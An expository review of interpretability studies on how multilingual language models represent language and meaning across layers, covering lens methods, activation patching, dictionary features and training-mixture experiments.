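Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts for which they knew an intermediate concept the model should compute. The Jacobian lens beat the logit lens on all six, modestly on two-step factual questions and substantially on the multilingual set. On another prompt, a face drawn in text characters, the Jacobian lens showed a coherent sequence of concepts, while the logit lens showed mostly noise. The model receives this drawing as ordinary text, so the example gives no evidence about photographs.

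One multilingual prompt asks in Chinese for the opposite of "小" (small). In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens shows the English words "big", "bigger" and "Chinese" alongside the Chinese answer, "大". The tuned lens goes straight to the answer, as Wendler and colleagues had worried it would.

Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the components of the residual stream along the lens directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", leaving the rest of the vector unchanged. The model answered "长" (long) instead of "大" (big). Since "long" is not the opposite of "small", the swap probably did more than change which of two plausible answers the model gave. The directions with English labels evidently affect the Chinese output.

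The paper concludes that the model in some sense works in English and separately represents the language into which it should translate. The swap result is equally compatible with language-neutral concepts. A neutral direction for "long" would also produce "长" in a Chinese context, and the lens might label it "long" only because that is its nearest English word. One test would be to swap the directions labelled "大" and "长" during an English prompt. If this changed the English answer just as easily, the English labels would have no special role.

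Averaging over prompts can favour English labels. For example, a language-neutral direction might promote "large" in English texts and "大" in Chinese texts, by one unit each. If nine prompts in ten are English, its average effect is 0.9 on "large" and 0.1 on "大". The Jacobian lens corrects for changes in representation between layers, but not for an imbalance between languages in the text used to build it.

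The lens's output is not always in English, however. When Claude Opus 4.5 was reading fabricated search results in an English conversation, the lens showed the Chinese character for "fake" next to English words such as "fraud". A feature for numerical limits in one of the team's SAEs also pointed towards words for "limit" in several languages. Both cases are easier to explain if a concept promotes related words in many languages than if it first becomes an English word.

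The visible part of a concept, a combination of 16 lens directions, accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance in the researchers' vector for it. This part nevertheless had most of the influence on what the model reported. In one experiment, the model was told to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the visible part put a different item among the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large swap in the remaining part. Wendler and colleagues had emphasized the large part of Llama 2's vectors that output words do not capture. The result in Sonnet suggests that the size of a hidden part is a poor guide to its importance, although the two studies define the visible part differently.

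Translation also depends on the directions that the Jacobian lens identifies. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active of these directions at each position in a band of layers, except those for words the model was already likely to output next. Sonnet's translations became much worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5, while its scores on multiple-choice questions hardly changed. The experiment does not show whether translation depends on English content in these directions.

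Another experiment shows that a word can appear in the lens without the model relying on it for every task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet eight passages without naming their language, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens for a Spanish passage. They then swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" at the token positions of the question. This changed Sonnet's answer about the passage's language to "French", its example of a famous author in that language from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, and its word for "hello" from "hola" to "bonjour". But when asked to continue the passage, Sonnet still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish text.

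Across the eight passages, the name of the language appeared about equally often in all these tasks. Swapping it changed the answer on nearly every trial when the model had to name the language or reason about it, but had little effect when the model only had to continue the text or detect a change of language. The word "Chinese" in the antonym prompt might therefore help determine the language of the answer, or it might just accompany that choice.

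## Changing language and content separately by patching

Activation patching between two translation prompts needs no labels, unlike the Sonnet experiments, in which researchers swapped directions that a lens had already labelled with words. If patching can change the language of the answer without changing its meaning, and vice versa, the model must handle the two at least partly separately.

### An Italian lemon and a Chinese book

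Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tried this on Llama 2 7B in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. Each prompt lists five translated words and then asks for a sixth. For example, one prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the other asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". The researchers copied the residual vector at the last token of the first prompt (the donor) into the same layer of the second (the recipient) and let the second run continue. They repeated this at each of the 32 layers, with 200 pairs of prompts.

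| Layer patched | Depth | Most likely answer | Language from | Concept from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | first 38% | 柠檬 (Chinese for "lemon") | recipient | recipient |
| 12–16 | 38–50% | "limone" (Italian for "lemon") | donor | recipient |
| 17–31 | second half | "libro" (Italian for "book") | donor | donor |

Neither prompt asks for the Italian word for "lemon". At layers 12 to 16, the donor's vector evidently contains the request for Italian but not yet the concept "book". The later layers still have to retrieve the word from earlier in the text, which in the recipient prompt is the French word for "lemon". From layer 17 on, the donor's vector also contains the concept.

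Before layer 12, the vector seems to contain nothing about the particular translation. Dumas and colleagues replaced it with vectors from prompts whose examples paired random words in random languages, leaving no task to infer. At layers 0 to 11, this did not lower the model's accuracy. They suggest that at this stage the last token, a quotation mark, only marks where the answer will go.

Patching the last token can't make the model output the Chinese for "book", because the language reaches that token before the concept does. The researchers therefore patched the word to be translated instead, replacing its vectors at a chosen layer and every layer after it. The model then gave the Chinese for "book" with high probability if the patch began at layer 15 or earlier. After that layer, information about the original word had already reached the last token.

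The "Italian lemon" stage was weaker in the same experiments on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen1.5 7B. Dumas and colleagues take this as a hint that these models determine the language and the concept more nearly at the same time.

### Averaging a concept over languages

These results don't yet establish that "book" has the same representation in every language. The model could represent "book" separately in German and Spanish and have a translation circuit for each pair of languages. Patching would still work, because the model could use its German-to-Chinese circuit instead of its French-to-Chinese one.

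To distinguish between the two hypotheses, Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for one concept over five prompts, each with a different input and output language. If the concept is shared, the average should blur only the language, as with the mixed Dutch and English vectors for Ottawa. If each language has its own version of the concept, the average should be a mixture of versions that no circuit can translate well.

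The vector averaged across languages worked better than the vector from a single language. Averaging over five prompts in the same pair of languages, with different example words, didn't improve results, so the benefit depends on having several languages. Dumas and colleagues compare it to a majority vote, in which languages with a clear representation of the word outweigh one without. They found the same gain in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen1.5 7B and the multilingual Aya 23 8B.

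The averaging result is good evidence for a shared concept, but separate features for each language could produce the same result if their effects add up. For example, suppose five languages each had their own "book" feature, and each feature raised the score of the Chinese word by 10 at full strength. In the average, each feature would have a fifth of its strength and contribute 2, so the total would still be 10. The average would fail to raise the score only if the features needed more than a fifth of their strength to have an effect. The result is more persuasive alongside the dictionary studies, which find individual features that respond to one concept in many languages.

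Chinese was both the output language of the recipient prompt and one of the five input languages in the average. A fifth of the average therefore came from the Chinese word that the model was supposed to produce, and some of the gain could come from copying that word.

Dumas and colleagues avoided this in a second experiment, where they averaged vectors from only non-English prompts and inserted them into a prompt that asked for a dictionary definition in English. Llama 2's definitions were about as good as those it wrote when given the word directly, or slightly better, judged by their similarity to reference definitions. The results were similar whether the vectors came from translation prompts or definition prompts.

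In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the averaging test with stricter rules. They left out English and both languages of the recipient prompt, and they required the whole translated word to be correct. Dumas and colleagues had checked only the first token, which can't distinguish "organ" from "organizer". Körner and colleagues tested EuroLLM 1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages, on 256 pairs of nouns. For most pairs of languages, the averaged vectors gave translations at least as accurate as those from ordinary prompting, even early in training.

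However, some of the improvement came from less ambiguity and less copying rather than from better translation. The French "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. Without patching, the model could translate it as "avocado", while patching in the average gave "attorney", which matched the answer key. Few other languages use one word for both, so averaging removes the ambiguity. With averaging, the model also translated the French "tour" as "tower" instead of copying it. Both changes are consistent with a shared representation of the intended meaning, but they make the gain in translation skill look larger than it was. For the rarest French and Spanish words, averaging caused more errors than it removed. Körner and colleagues suggest that languages are poorly aligned for rare concepts.

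Both studies used nouns, and Dumas and colleagues chose only nouns for things one can picture. They did not test a word such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, which has no ready equivalent in most languages.

### Does the language always come first?

Factual questions seem at first to reverse the order in which language and content are set. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) copied the last token's vector from an English sentence such as "France's capital is" into a Spanish sentence about France's official language. In the middle layers of XGLM 7.5B and EuroLLM 9B, this often made the model name the capital in Spanish. The vector already specified what to look up, but not yet the language of the answer.

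In a second test, both sentences asked for a capital, but of different countries. Patching slightly later layers often made the model output the capital of the country in the Spanish sentence, but with its English name. The patch had transferred the language but not the answer, so the order was the relation (capital of), then the language, then the answer.

This result is compatible with that of Dumas and colleagues, although they describe it as the opposite of theirs. In both tasks, the model determines the output language before the answer. A factual question also includes a relation, which arrives even earlier, whereas in word translation the task and the output language are almost the same thing. The order may also depend on the architecture. In mT5, where a separate encoder processes the whole input first, Fierro and colleagues found that the relation and the language reached the last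 token at about the same time.

Transformers may determine word order and the language of the words at different layers. French puts most adjectives after the noun and Dutch puts them before it, so the first word of a translated phrase shows which order the model is using. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) used this in a patching experiment on Llama 3 8B. The recipient prompt's answer was "green car" in French, which begins with "voiture" (car), and the donor prompt's was "red chair" in Dutch, which begins with "rode" (red). Patching at layer 14 of 32 changed only the word order, giving "verte", the French for "green". Patching at layer 17 also changed the language, giving "groene", the Dutch for "green", and patching at layer 19 also changed the concept, giving "rode".

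This sequence held in eight of the nine combinations of three models and three sentence types. In the ninth, word order and language changed at the same layer. But the effect on word order alone was mostly modest, and negligible in mGPT, the smallest model. Language also fully determines word order in these sentences, so the early signal could be a rough indication of the kind of language required rather than a separate plan for the grammar.

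Whole sentences are harder to patch because the answer has many tokens, and it is unclear where to intervene. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) corrupted a set of example translations in two ways. One version had correct translations in a mixture of languages, and the other had translations in the right language with unrelated meanings. The researchers found the token at which the corrupted examples changed the model's prediction most, then restored attention heads one at a time to see which ones repaired the prediction.

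Mostly different heads repaired the damage to language and the damage to meaning. In Gemma 3 12B, the top 5% of heads for language and the top 5% for meaning had an overlap score of 0.13, which means that the two groups of about 50 heads had about 12 in common. Two random groups of this size would share two or three by chance.

Lasnier and colleagues then added the typical output of about 1% of the heads from each group while the model read a sentence with no instruction. The model translated the sentence about as well as it did with an explicit instruction. The vectors for meaning also worked almost as well for other language pairs. But they represent the task of preserving meaning, not the meaning of any particular sentence.

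### One text translated well and badly

*Language Defaults Before Content*, by Shenbin Qian and Yves Scherrer, examines when information about a particular sentence arrives. They looked for texts that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. For example, Gemma 3 4B may translate a text well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into English. Both runs have the same content, so copying a vector from the successful run into the failing one can show what the failing run lacked.

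The experiment covered 22 pairs of translation directions. Some pairs had the same output language, as in this example, so patching could improve only the content. Others had the same input language but different output languages, such as English into Norwegian Nynorsk and English into Swedish. The rest differed in both input and output language.

Each prompt gave five example translations and ended with the text to translate, the name of the output language, and a colon. Qian and Scherrer changed only the vector at that final colon, in one layer, while the model chose the first token of the translation. The model wrote the rest without further changes, although it could still attend to the altered position.

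A better translation after patching could mean that the vector supplied the content of the text, or just a general signal such as "write in English". The researchers therefore compared four donors:

| Donor | What goes into the failing run | Specific to this text? |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | The vector from the successful translation of the same text | yes |
| Shuffled | The vector from the successful translation of a different text | no |
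| Mean | The average vector from all successful runs, rescaled to a typical length | no |
| Mean difference | The average successful vector minus the average failing one, added to the existing vector | no |

If all four donors have the same effect, that effect can't depend on the content of the text. If only the matched donor helps, content is the likely explanation.

### English, then content, then the final language

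The first jump appeared in six pairs where the successful run was into English and the failing run was into another language. Qian and Scherrer compared the output with the correct English translation using chrF++, a score from 0 to 100 for shared sequences of characters and words. Before layer 15 of 34, patching raised this score by less than 2 points. Then it rose sharply for every donor:

| Donor | Gain at layer 15 | Gain at layer 16 |
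|---|---|---|
| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Mean difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

The score rose mainly because the model switched to English. After patching, between 68 and 94% of outputs were in English, depending on the pair. A vector from an unrelated text worked as well as one from the same text, because the model could still attend to the original text at earlier positions. Adding the mean difference also switched the language, so the switch behaves like a single direction that is the same for every text.

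The content began to matter one layer later, at layer 17. In the seven pairs with the same output language, the matched donor raised the score by 1.79 points, while the shuffled donor lowered it by 2.35, as one would expect if its vector contained the wrong content. The two donors also differed at layer 16, though by only 0.43 points, so content may begin to arrive slightly earlier.

The jump was much clearer in a reading test. Qian and Scherrer took multiple-choice questions that Gemma answered wrongly in one language and correctly in another, and patched the last token before the answer. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean donors, it stayed at about 0.25, which is chance for four options. Qian and Scherrer argue that the content stage is a property of the model and not just of translation, since it appears at the same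 layer in both tasks.

The matched donor probably transfers the answer here, a letter from A to D. This letter is the same in both languages, so it would transfer even if the model understood the passage completely differently in each. The translation test has a similar weakness. When the output language is the same, the donor's vector could contain the first English word of a good translation instead of a language-neutral idea. The experiments therefore give good evidence about when text-specific information becomes available, but the evidence that languages share it comes mainly from the averaging tests.

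If the successful run was into a language other than English, the output usually switched later, at layers 22 to 24, and less often. Patching a run into Khmer with a donor for Chinese changed at most 44% of outputs to Chinese. Between closely related languages, only 12% switched from Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian, so the switching layers for these pairs are estimated from few examples. However, the logit lens results are consistent with a late switch, since Cyrillic and Chinese characters become likely from about layer 24.

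Qian and Scherrer conclude that the model first defaults to English, then acquires the content, and finally settles the output language. The switch alone doesn't establish that English is a default, because the donor prompts had explicitly asked for English. The main argument for a default is that requests for most other languages have no comparable effect until much later. But requests for German also take effect early, so the first stage may be a preference for well-resourced languages in the Latin alphabet.

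This would also explain why Dumas and colleagues found that the model determines the output language before the concept. The output language of their donor prompt was Italian, another well-resourced language in the Latin alphabet. The order might have been different if the donor's output language had been Ukrainian and the recipient's Russian.

### The same order in Qwen and Llama

Qian and Scherrer repeated the experiments on two larger models from other developers. The layers differ, but the order is the same:

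| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 (47%) | 18 (56%) | 13 (41%) |
| Content | 17 (50%) | 19 (59%) | 14 (44%) |
| Final language, close relatives | 24 (71%) | 28 (88%) | 24 (75%) |
| Reading accuracy, matched donor, last layer | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Reading accuracy, shuffled donor, last layer | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

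In Qwen, as in Gemma, using a donor from the same text made no significant difference at the English switch. The stages are less distinct in Llama, where the effect builds up over layers 10 to 13. At layer 13, the matched donor already has a small but statistically significant advantage of 0.74 points, or 1.6% of the total effect at that layer. One layer later the share is 13%, so content still arrives mostly after the switch.

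The exact layers also seem to depend on the task. In *Separating Syntax from Language*, the concept changed at layer 19 in Llama 3 8B, a close relative of Llama 3.1 8B with the same number of layers. The model may use the last token differently for a single noun phrase than for the beginning of a long sentence.

Patching shows where information is available, which can differ from where the model computes it. Qian and Scherrer changed one position and one layer at a time, so they could have missed a signal spread over several positions or one that requires changes at several layers. They also chose the texts with an automatic quality score that may be less reliable for languages such as Kashmiri.

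### Which switches the dictionary can reproduce

If a single direction switches Gemma to English, one might expect a few SAE features to do the same. Qian and Scherrer tested this with the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries of about 262,000 features. They took the direction $r$, the mean difference between successful and failing runs, and measured how much of it the 50 most relevant features could reproduce in any combination:

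$$R^2_{50} = 1 - \frac{\min_{\beta}\lVert r - X\beta\rVert^2}{\lVert r\rVert^2}.$$

The columns of $X$ are the directions of the 50 features, and $\beta$ contains the best weights for them. A value of 1 means the features reproduce $r$ exactly. For the English pairs, the value was 0.80 at layer 13, fell to 0.48 at layer 15 and 0.54 at layer 16, and recovered to 0.76 at layer 17. The features therefore reproduce the direction least accurately at the layers where it changes the output language. Using 100 features instead of 50 raised the value at layer 15 only to 0.54.

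They then intervened on features directly. At each layer, they chose three to seven features whose top examples matched the languages, then removed those of the failing run's language, added those of English, or did both. Between 0 and 5% of outputs were in English, the same as without intervention. With the matched, mean and mean-difference donors, which use the whole vector, 76 to 97% of outputs were in English at the layer where each pair switches. Larger feature sets, a smaller dictionary and steering at four times the strength did not change the negative result for the feature interventions.

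The dictionary reconstructs Gemma's vectors with an error of only 4 to 10% of their length. But the difference between a run that outputs English and one that outputs Chinese may also be a small part of the vector, so the error could contain much of what switches the language. One could test this by patching in only the part of the direction that the 50 features can reproduce, and then only the remainder.

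The features were more successful at isolating content. Qian and Scherrer divided the features in each successful vector into those active in at least 90% of the texts for that pair and text-specific ones active in fewer. They then removed the text-specific features from the matched donor. At layer 16, this improved the result by 4.60 points and preserved the switch to English. From layer 17 on, it made the result worse, by 3.58 points at layer 17 and 18.48 at layer 28. Removing the same amount of activity from random features did more harm at every layer. This supports the view that content begins to matter at layer 17, without relying on a comparison of matched and shuffled donors.

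Closely related languages gave the reverse of the English result. At layers 24 and 25, 50 features reproduced 91 to 95% of the direction that separates Nynorsk from Swedish or Ukrainian from Russian, but adding or removing them had no measurable effect on the output language. Even copying the whole vector switched only 6 to 7% of outputs, compared with 0 to 3% without patching, so the features had almost no effect to reproduce. Patching the same layer switched 76% of outputs in a comparable pair when the donor's output language was English.

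The choice between two related languages may depend on positions other than the last token. The prompt still contains five example translations into Ukrainian, and the model can attend to them for every token it generates. If Ukrainian and Russian translations begin with similar words, changing only the first step may have little effect on the output. Qian and Scherrer conclude that a clear representation in the dictionary and an effect at the last token are independent.

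Qian and Scherrer could test this only partly in the other models. In Qwen, the selected features again failed to switch the output to English, while whole vectors switched 50 to 79% of outputs. But Qwen's dictionaries have a reconstruction fidelity of only 0.45 to 0.73 at this position, compared with 0.90 to 0.96 for Gemma's on the same scale, so the part they fail to reconstruct could contain the information that switches the language. Qian and Scherrer did not run the test on Llama, where the dictionaries reach 0.26 to 0.55 and they found no features that responded to only one language.

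## What training on controlled language mixtures shows

Gemma may switch to English early because English dominated its training text, or because of something in the design of transformers. Patching a finished model cannot separate these causes, so researchers have to train models on different mixtures of languages. Harrasse and colleagues did this with small models, varying only the share of English.

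### Nine models and a balanced tokenizer

Four of the models follow the design of OpenAI's GPT-2, with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and were trained on web text. Another four have 4 layers and about 68 million parameters, and were trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, translated into all the study's languages. Within each group, the models differ in how much of their training text was English: 90, 70, 50 or 20%. German, French, Arabic and Chinese divided the rest equally. A ninth model, with 12 layers, was trained on equal parts of these four languages, without English.

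The total amount of text stayed the same, at 3.55 billion tokens for the 12-layer models, so each of the smaller languages had about 89 million tokens in the 90% mixture and 710 million in the 20% mixture. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of being a small minority from the effect of having little text.

Tokenizers trained mostly on English tend to break other languages into more pieces, which could make a model look biased when the tokenization is the cause. Harrasse and colleagues trained their tokenizer on equal amounts of all five languages. They also trained their CLTs on activations sampled equally from each language, which avoids dictionaries trained mainly on English. The CLTs have 24,576 features per layer and were trained on sequences of only 16 tokens, so they may miss features that depend on a longer context.

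Even with 90% English, the 12-layer models predicted text in the other languages competitively, although a larger English share could slightly worsen the results.

### The entropy score

To measure how evenly the languages use a feature, Harrasse and colleagues use an entropy like that of SAE-LAPE, but count sequences instead of tokens. Of the sequences that activate the feature at least once, let $p_l$ be the share in language $l$. The score is

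$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \ln p_l .$$

Dividing the sum by $\ln 5$ makes the maximum score 1, which a feature reaches when its share is 0.2 in each language. If its share is 0.8 in one language and 0.05 in each of the other four, the sum is $0.8 \times 0.223 + 4 \times 0.05 \times 2.996 = 0.78$, and dividing by $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ gives a score of about 0.48.

Quite different features can have similar middling scores. A feature that fires equally often in French and German and never in any other language scores 0.43, slightly less than the feature that fires mostly in one language.

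For each layer, the researchers average the features' scores, weighted by how often each feature fires, so a few frequent features can dominate the average. Suppose a late layer has 100 shared concept features, each active on 0.2% of tokens, and one French feature active on 12% of tokens. The shared features have a total weight of 0.20 and the French feature has a weight of 0.12, so the average score is $0.20/0.32 = 0.63$. Without the French feature, it would be 1. The average can therefore fall in the late layers even if the concept features there are shared as much as before.

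The researchers calculated the score both from a large sample of text and from only the 100 sequences that activate each feature most. The results had a similar shape but differed in the earliest layers. Many features there respond to a single token but also fire weakly on unrelated tokens in other languages, which makes them look multilingual in the large sample. The main results therefore use the top 100 sequences.

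### The rise and fall with depth

In all the 12-layer models trained on these mixtures, the score is low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the output. The model trained without English has almost the same curve, with its peak at layers 5 and 6. The pattern therefore does not require English or any other dominant language. Two of this model's four languages do not use the Latin alphabet, so shared spelling is unlikely to explain the whole peak.

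Attribution graphs showed a similar pattern for individual prompts. For "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", middle-layer features formed multilingual groups in all five languages. For "It was a piece" and "J'ai bu une tasse" ("I drank a cup"), where the next word is a preposition, the groups stayed mostly specific to one language. This matches the difference Schut and colleagues found between content words and function words with the logit lens. Harrasse and colleagues assembled these groups by hand, using each feature's automatic description and top examples.

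The curve for Llama 3.2 1B also rises and falls, but jumps at the final layer. The researchers attribute the jump to features with very small activations, which add little to the reconstruction but count as active in the score.

In the 4-layer models, the score is similar in every layer. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the pattern appears only in models above a minimum size. This is plausible because four layers leave little room for separate stages of assembling words, processing meaning and choosing output words. But the 4-layer models also learned from simpler text, with the same stories in every language. Training a 12-layer model on TinyStories, or a 4-layer model on web text, would show whether depth or data made the scores similar across layers.

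The rise and fall also appears in much larger models when sharing is measured differently. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) compared 21 models with up to 14 billion parameters on translated sentences in ten languages. One of their measures, interlingual local overlap (ILO), is based on how many languages appear among the five nearest neighbours of each token's vector. It ranges from 0, when the languages are completely separate, to 1, when they are fully mixed. In Qwen3, SmolLM3 and all but the smallest BLOOM models, measures of sharing increased through the middle layers and fell towards the output.

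### Architecture or data

Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the shared space is "an architectural property rather than a consequence of language dominance". Their model trained without English supports the claim that language dominance is not the cause. The claim that the architecture is the cause is harder to defend, because they varied only the language mixture and the number of layers. The pattern disappeared when they reduced the number of layers.

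Holmström and colleagues' results show that a transformer does not develop much sharing whatever its training text:

| Model | Training text | ILO | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 180 billion tokens, nearly all English | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| BLOOM 560M | 350 billion tokens, about 70% non-English | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | the same | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| XGLM 4.5B | 30 languages | 0.44 | 0.55 |
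| Qwen3 8B | about 36 trillion tokens, 119 languages | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 11.2 trillion tokens, about 12% multilingual web text | 0.70 | 0.65 |

OPT has a standard transformer design, but its training data included other languages only incidentally, and its languages overlap little. SmolLM3 has the highest overlap in the table, although most of its training text is English. The other 12 per cent of its 11.2 trillion tokens is about 1.3 trillion tokens, more than five times as much non-English text as BLOOM had. The amount of text in a language may therefore matter more than its share, although these models also differ in many other ways.

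The last column is each model's average accuracy in other languages on five tasks, such as reading comprehension, after the researchers fine-tuned it on English examples. Across the 21 models, the rank correlation between ILO and this score was 0.90, and the association held after controlling for model size, model family and task. Models with more sharing therefore tend to transfer more of what they learn in English to other languages. The correlation doesn't establish that sharing is the cause, since a model that has seen more text in a language may do better on both measures.

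The choice of measure can change how mixed a model's languages appear. On another measure, which compares languages only along the directions where the vectors vary most, XGLM scored 0.03, the same as OPT. In BLOOM 7.1B, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, two directions account for 98% of the variance at the layer where this measure peaks. Information about the language of the text lies mostly in the other directions, so ignoring them makes the languages look more mixed than they are. Holmström and colleagues compared four measures and recommend ILO, which uses the whole vector.

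Even in the model without English, the training text could have linked the languages. Names, numbers and punctuation appear in all of them, and French and German share many words. Web pages include translations of the same articles and manuals, and pages in any of the four languages may contain English phrases. The link is most direct in TinyStories, where each story exists in every language. A stricter test would give each language its own set of tokens, even for digits and names, and use texts on different subjects for each language. If the middle layers still merged the languages, these links could not be the reason.

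Harrasse and colleagues also report that the mixture affects the features themselves, but this evidence is hard to interpret. They call a feature specific to a language if it fires on at least 3% of tokens and at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature can then belong to two languages only if exactly half of its sequences are in each, so the features of different languages should barely overlap. Yet the overlap with English mentioned earlier, which was calculated from these features, rose from 77 to 84% with the share of English. The calculation must have differed from the definition. Chinese and Arabic also overlap more than French and German, which would be surprising for features tied to particular languages. Until someone explains these results, the rise is weak evidence that more English brings the features of other languages closer to those of English.

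### When shared features form

A model could learn separate features for each language and merge them later, or it could build shared features from the start. Studies of checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) seem to conflict on which happens.

In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) trained separate SAEs on layer 12 of 24 at six checkpoints of LLM-jp-3 1.8B, a Japanese and English model. They then classified each feature using up to 50 of the texts that activated it most. If at least 90% of these texts were in one language, they assigned the feature to that language. Otherwise, they called it mixed.

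At the earliest checkpoints, most features were mixed, but they fired on apparently random fragments. By step 10,000 of 988,240, more features responded to only one language, such as one for the English word "known" and one for "設備" (equipment). Later the share of mixed features rose again, and many now had a recognizable meaning in both languages, such as passages that define a term or descriptions of a substance's colour and smell. Inaba and colleagues conclude that the model learns each language before it learns the correspondences between them.

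The first stage also exposes a weakness of entropy scores. A feature that fires at random will fire about equally often in every language, so it scores close to 1. A high score is evidence of a shared concept only when the texts that activate the feature also have something in common.

*Crosscoding Through Time* found a similar order in BLOOM 1B. To follow the same feature through training, it used a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on several checkpoints together. After 6 billion tokens, the model had a separate feature for the main verb in English, while many of the features shared by several languages detected punctuation. A feature for the concept "boss", active on "chief", "jefe" and "chefe", was important at both 6 and 55 billion tokens. Between 55 and 341 billion tokens, accuracy on subject–verb agreement hardly changed. Over the same period, the languages came to share clearly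 more of their ten most important features, especially the languages written in the Latin alphabet, so sharing can evidently keep growing after a model has learned the task.

*Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024) tracked the neurons that encode linguistic properties in three sizes of BLOOM. The overlap in these neurons between languages tended to increase during training but sometimes dropped sharply, particularly in the smaller models. The overlap also correlated strongly with how well abilities transferred between languages.

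By contrast, Körner and colleagues found a shared concept space early in the training of EuroLLM 1.7B. They applied their patching test to 26 checkpoints and added a control that took the vector for a concept from a prompt that copied an English word. If the model had first built an English space and later extended it to other languages, the English vectors should have worked well long before the vectors averaged over other languages. The English vectors were only slightly better at first for English output, and they were no better than the averaged vectors for Chinese and Russian output.

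The studies may conflict less than they appear to, because "early" refers to different amounts of training text in each. EuroLLM was trained on 4 trillion tokens, so if the checkpoints are evenly spaced, the first one comes after about 150 billion. LLM-jp-3's training corpus has 1.7 trillion tokens, so if the model was trained on it once, step 10,000 came after about 17 billion. A stage with separate languages at 6 or 17 billion tokens could have ended before Körner and colleagues' first measurement. EuroLLM's training data also included translated sentence pairs from the beginning, which may have sped up the merging. Patching also tests whether the model can use a concept vector, which might be possible while many of its features are still specific to one language.

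The last tenth of EuroLLM's training gives some evidence on the effect of translated text. Until then, most translated pairs had English on one side, but in the last tenth the developers used text aligned across several languages. Translation improved, especially for less common languages such as Polish, Finnish and Estonian. Körner and colleagues take this as a sign that small amounts of such text help to align languages. However, the developers also cut web text from 77% to 47% of the mixture at the same point and raised high-quality text, such as Wikipedia and books, from 9% to 34%. Either change could have contributed to the improvement.

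### How late layers restore the language

After the middle layers represent a meaning in a form common to all languages, later layers must convert it into the right language. In Harrasse and colleagues' graphs, a small set of very frequent features in the last layers does much of this conversion. In the model with 20% English, these features fire on 50 to 100% of the tokens in their language. They are mostly inactive at the beginning of a sequence, when the first few letters could still be English, French or German.

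In the graphs, these features take much of their input directly from the tokens' embeddings and from early-layer features, many of which respond to a single word. Since the residual stream preserves what early layers write, information about the language can reach the last layers without passing through the shared features. Haiku has a similar separate path, with features for an opening quotation mark in a particular language. In these small models, such features appeared only on certain prompts. On ordinary text, the small models seem to get information about the language from the words themselves.

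To test the late features, Harrasse and colleagues set those of one language to zero and added those of another, using the activations from a translated prompt. This moved the word in the new language much higher in the model's ranking, but to make it the top prediction, they usually had to change more features or try different strengths. The late features therefore influence the choice of language but do not determine it alone. The researchers give examples but no success rate, so it is unclear how often the method works.

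A higher rank is also an easier criterion to meet than a change in the output. When Qian and Scherrer changed a few language features in Gemma, the output did not switch to English, but the English words may still have moved up the ranking.

The dominant language had fewer of these frequent features than the others, in both the GPT-2-style models and Llama. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that English is the default output and so needs less explicit marking, which fits the evidence from Haiku. But English was the only language they made dominant. Training a model on 90% Arabic would test whether the default depends on the training data.

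### Why weaker languages still fail

A model that can answer a question in English often cannot answer it in Arabic, even when the two languages share its middle layers and it has seen equal amounts of both. Harrasse and colleagues trace the failures to three points in the model's processing.

The problem starts with the tokenizer, which splits an Arabic word into 1.97 pieces on average and an English word into 1.53. In English, "reading" becomes "read" and "ing", which both mean something. The Arabic word for "radar" becomes "al-r", "ad" and "ar". According to the paper, 89% of Arabic fragments carry no meaning, compared with 58% of English ones. The first few layers have to recombine the fragments into words before they can process the meaning. The more a language's words were split, the weaker the connection from the tokens to the features needed for the answer, with a correlation of −0.82.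 Balanced data alone does not solve this, since the tokenizer was trained on equal amounts of each language. The researchers attribute the remaining difference to the structure of Arabic words, which the tokenizer's method of merging frequent character sequences handles poorly.

Later in the computation, the features for the answer can be too weak. Given the prompt 'The opposite of "men" is "', one circuit in the models leads to "women" and a competing one copies "men". The model trained on the 90% English mixture failed in Arabic, and its Arabic graph lacked a group of features for men and women that was present with the 50% mixture. Adding this group to the failing run produced the correct answer. With the most balanced mixture, the model failed only in Arabic on "Football, cycling, baseball are all", and strengthening features that promote words for sports corrected the answer.

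These repairs show that the later layers can produce the Arabic word when the right features are strong enough. They are weaker evidence about why the model failed, because adding features that promote "sports" would favour that answer whatever the original fault was. The researchers also searched strengths of up to 30 to find one that worked, and a group of features missing from a pruned graph may still have been active.

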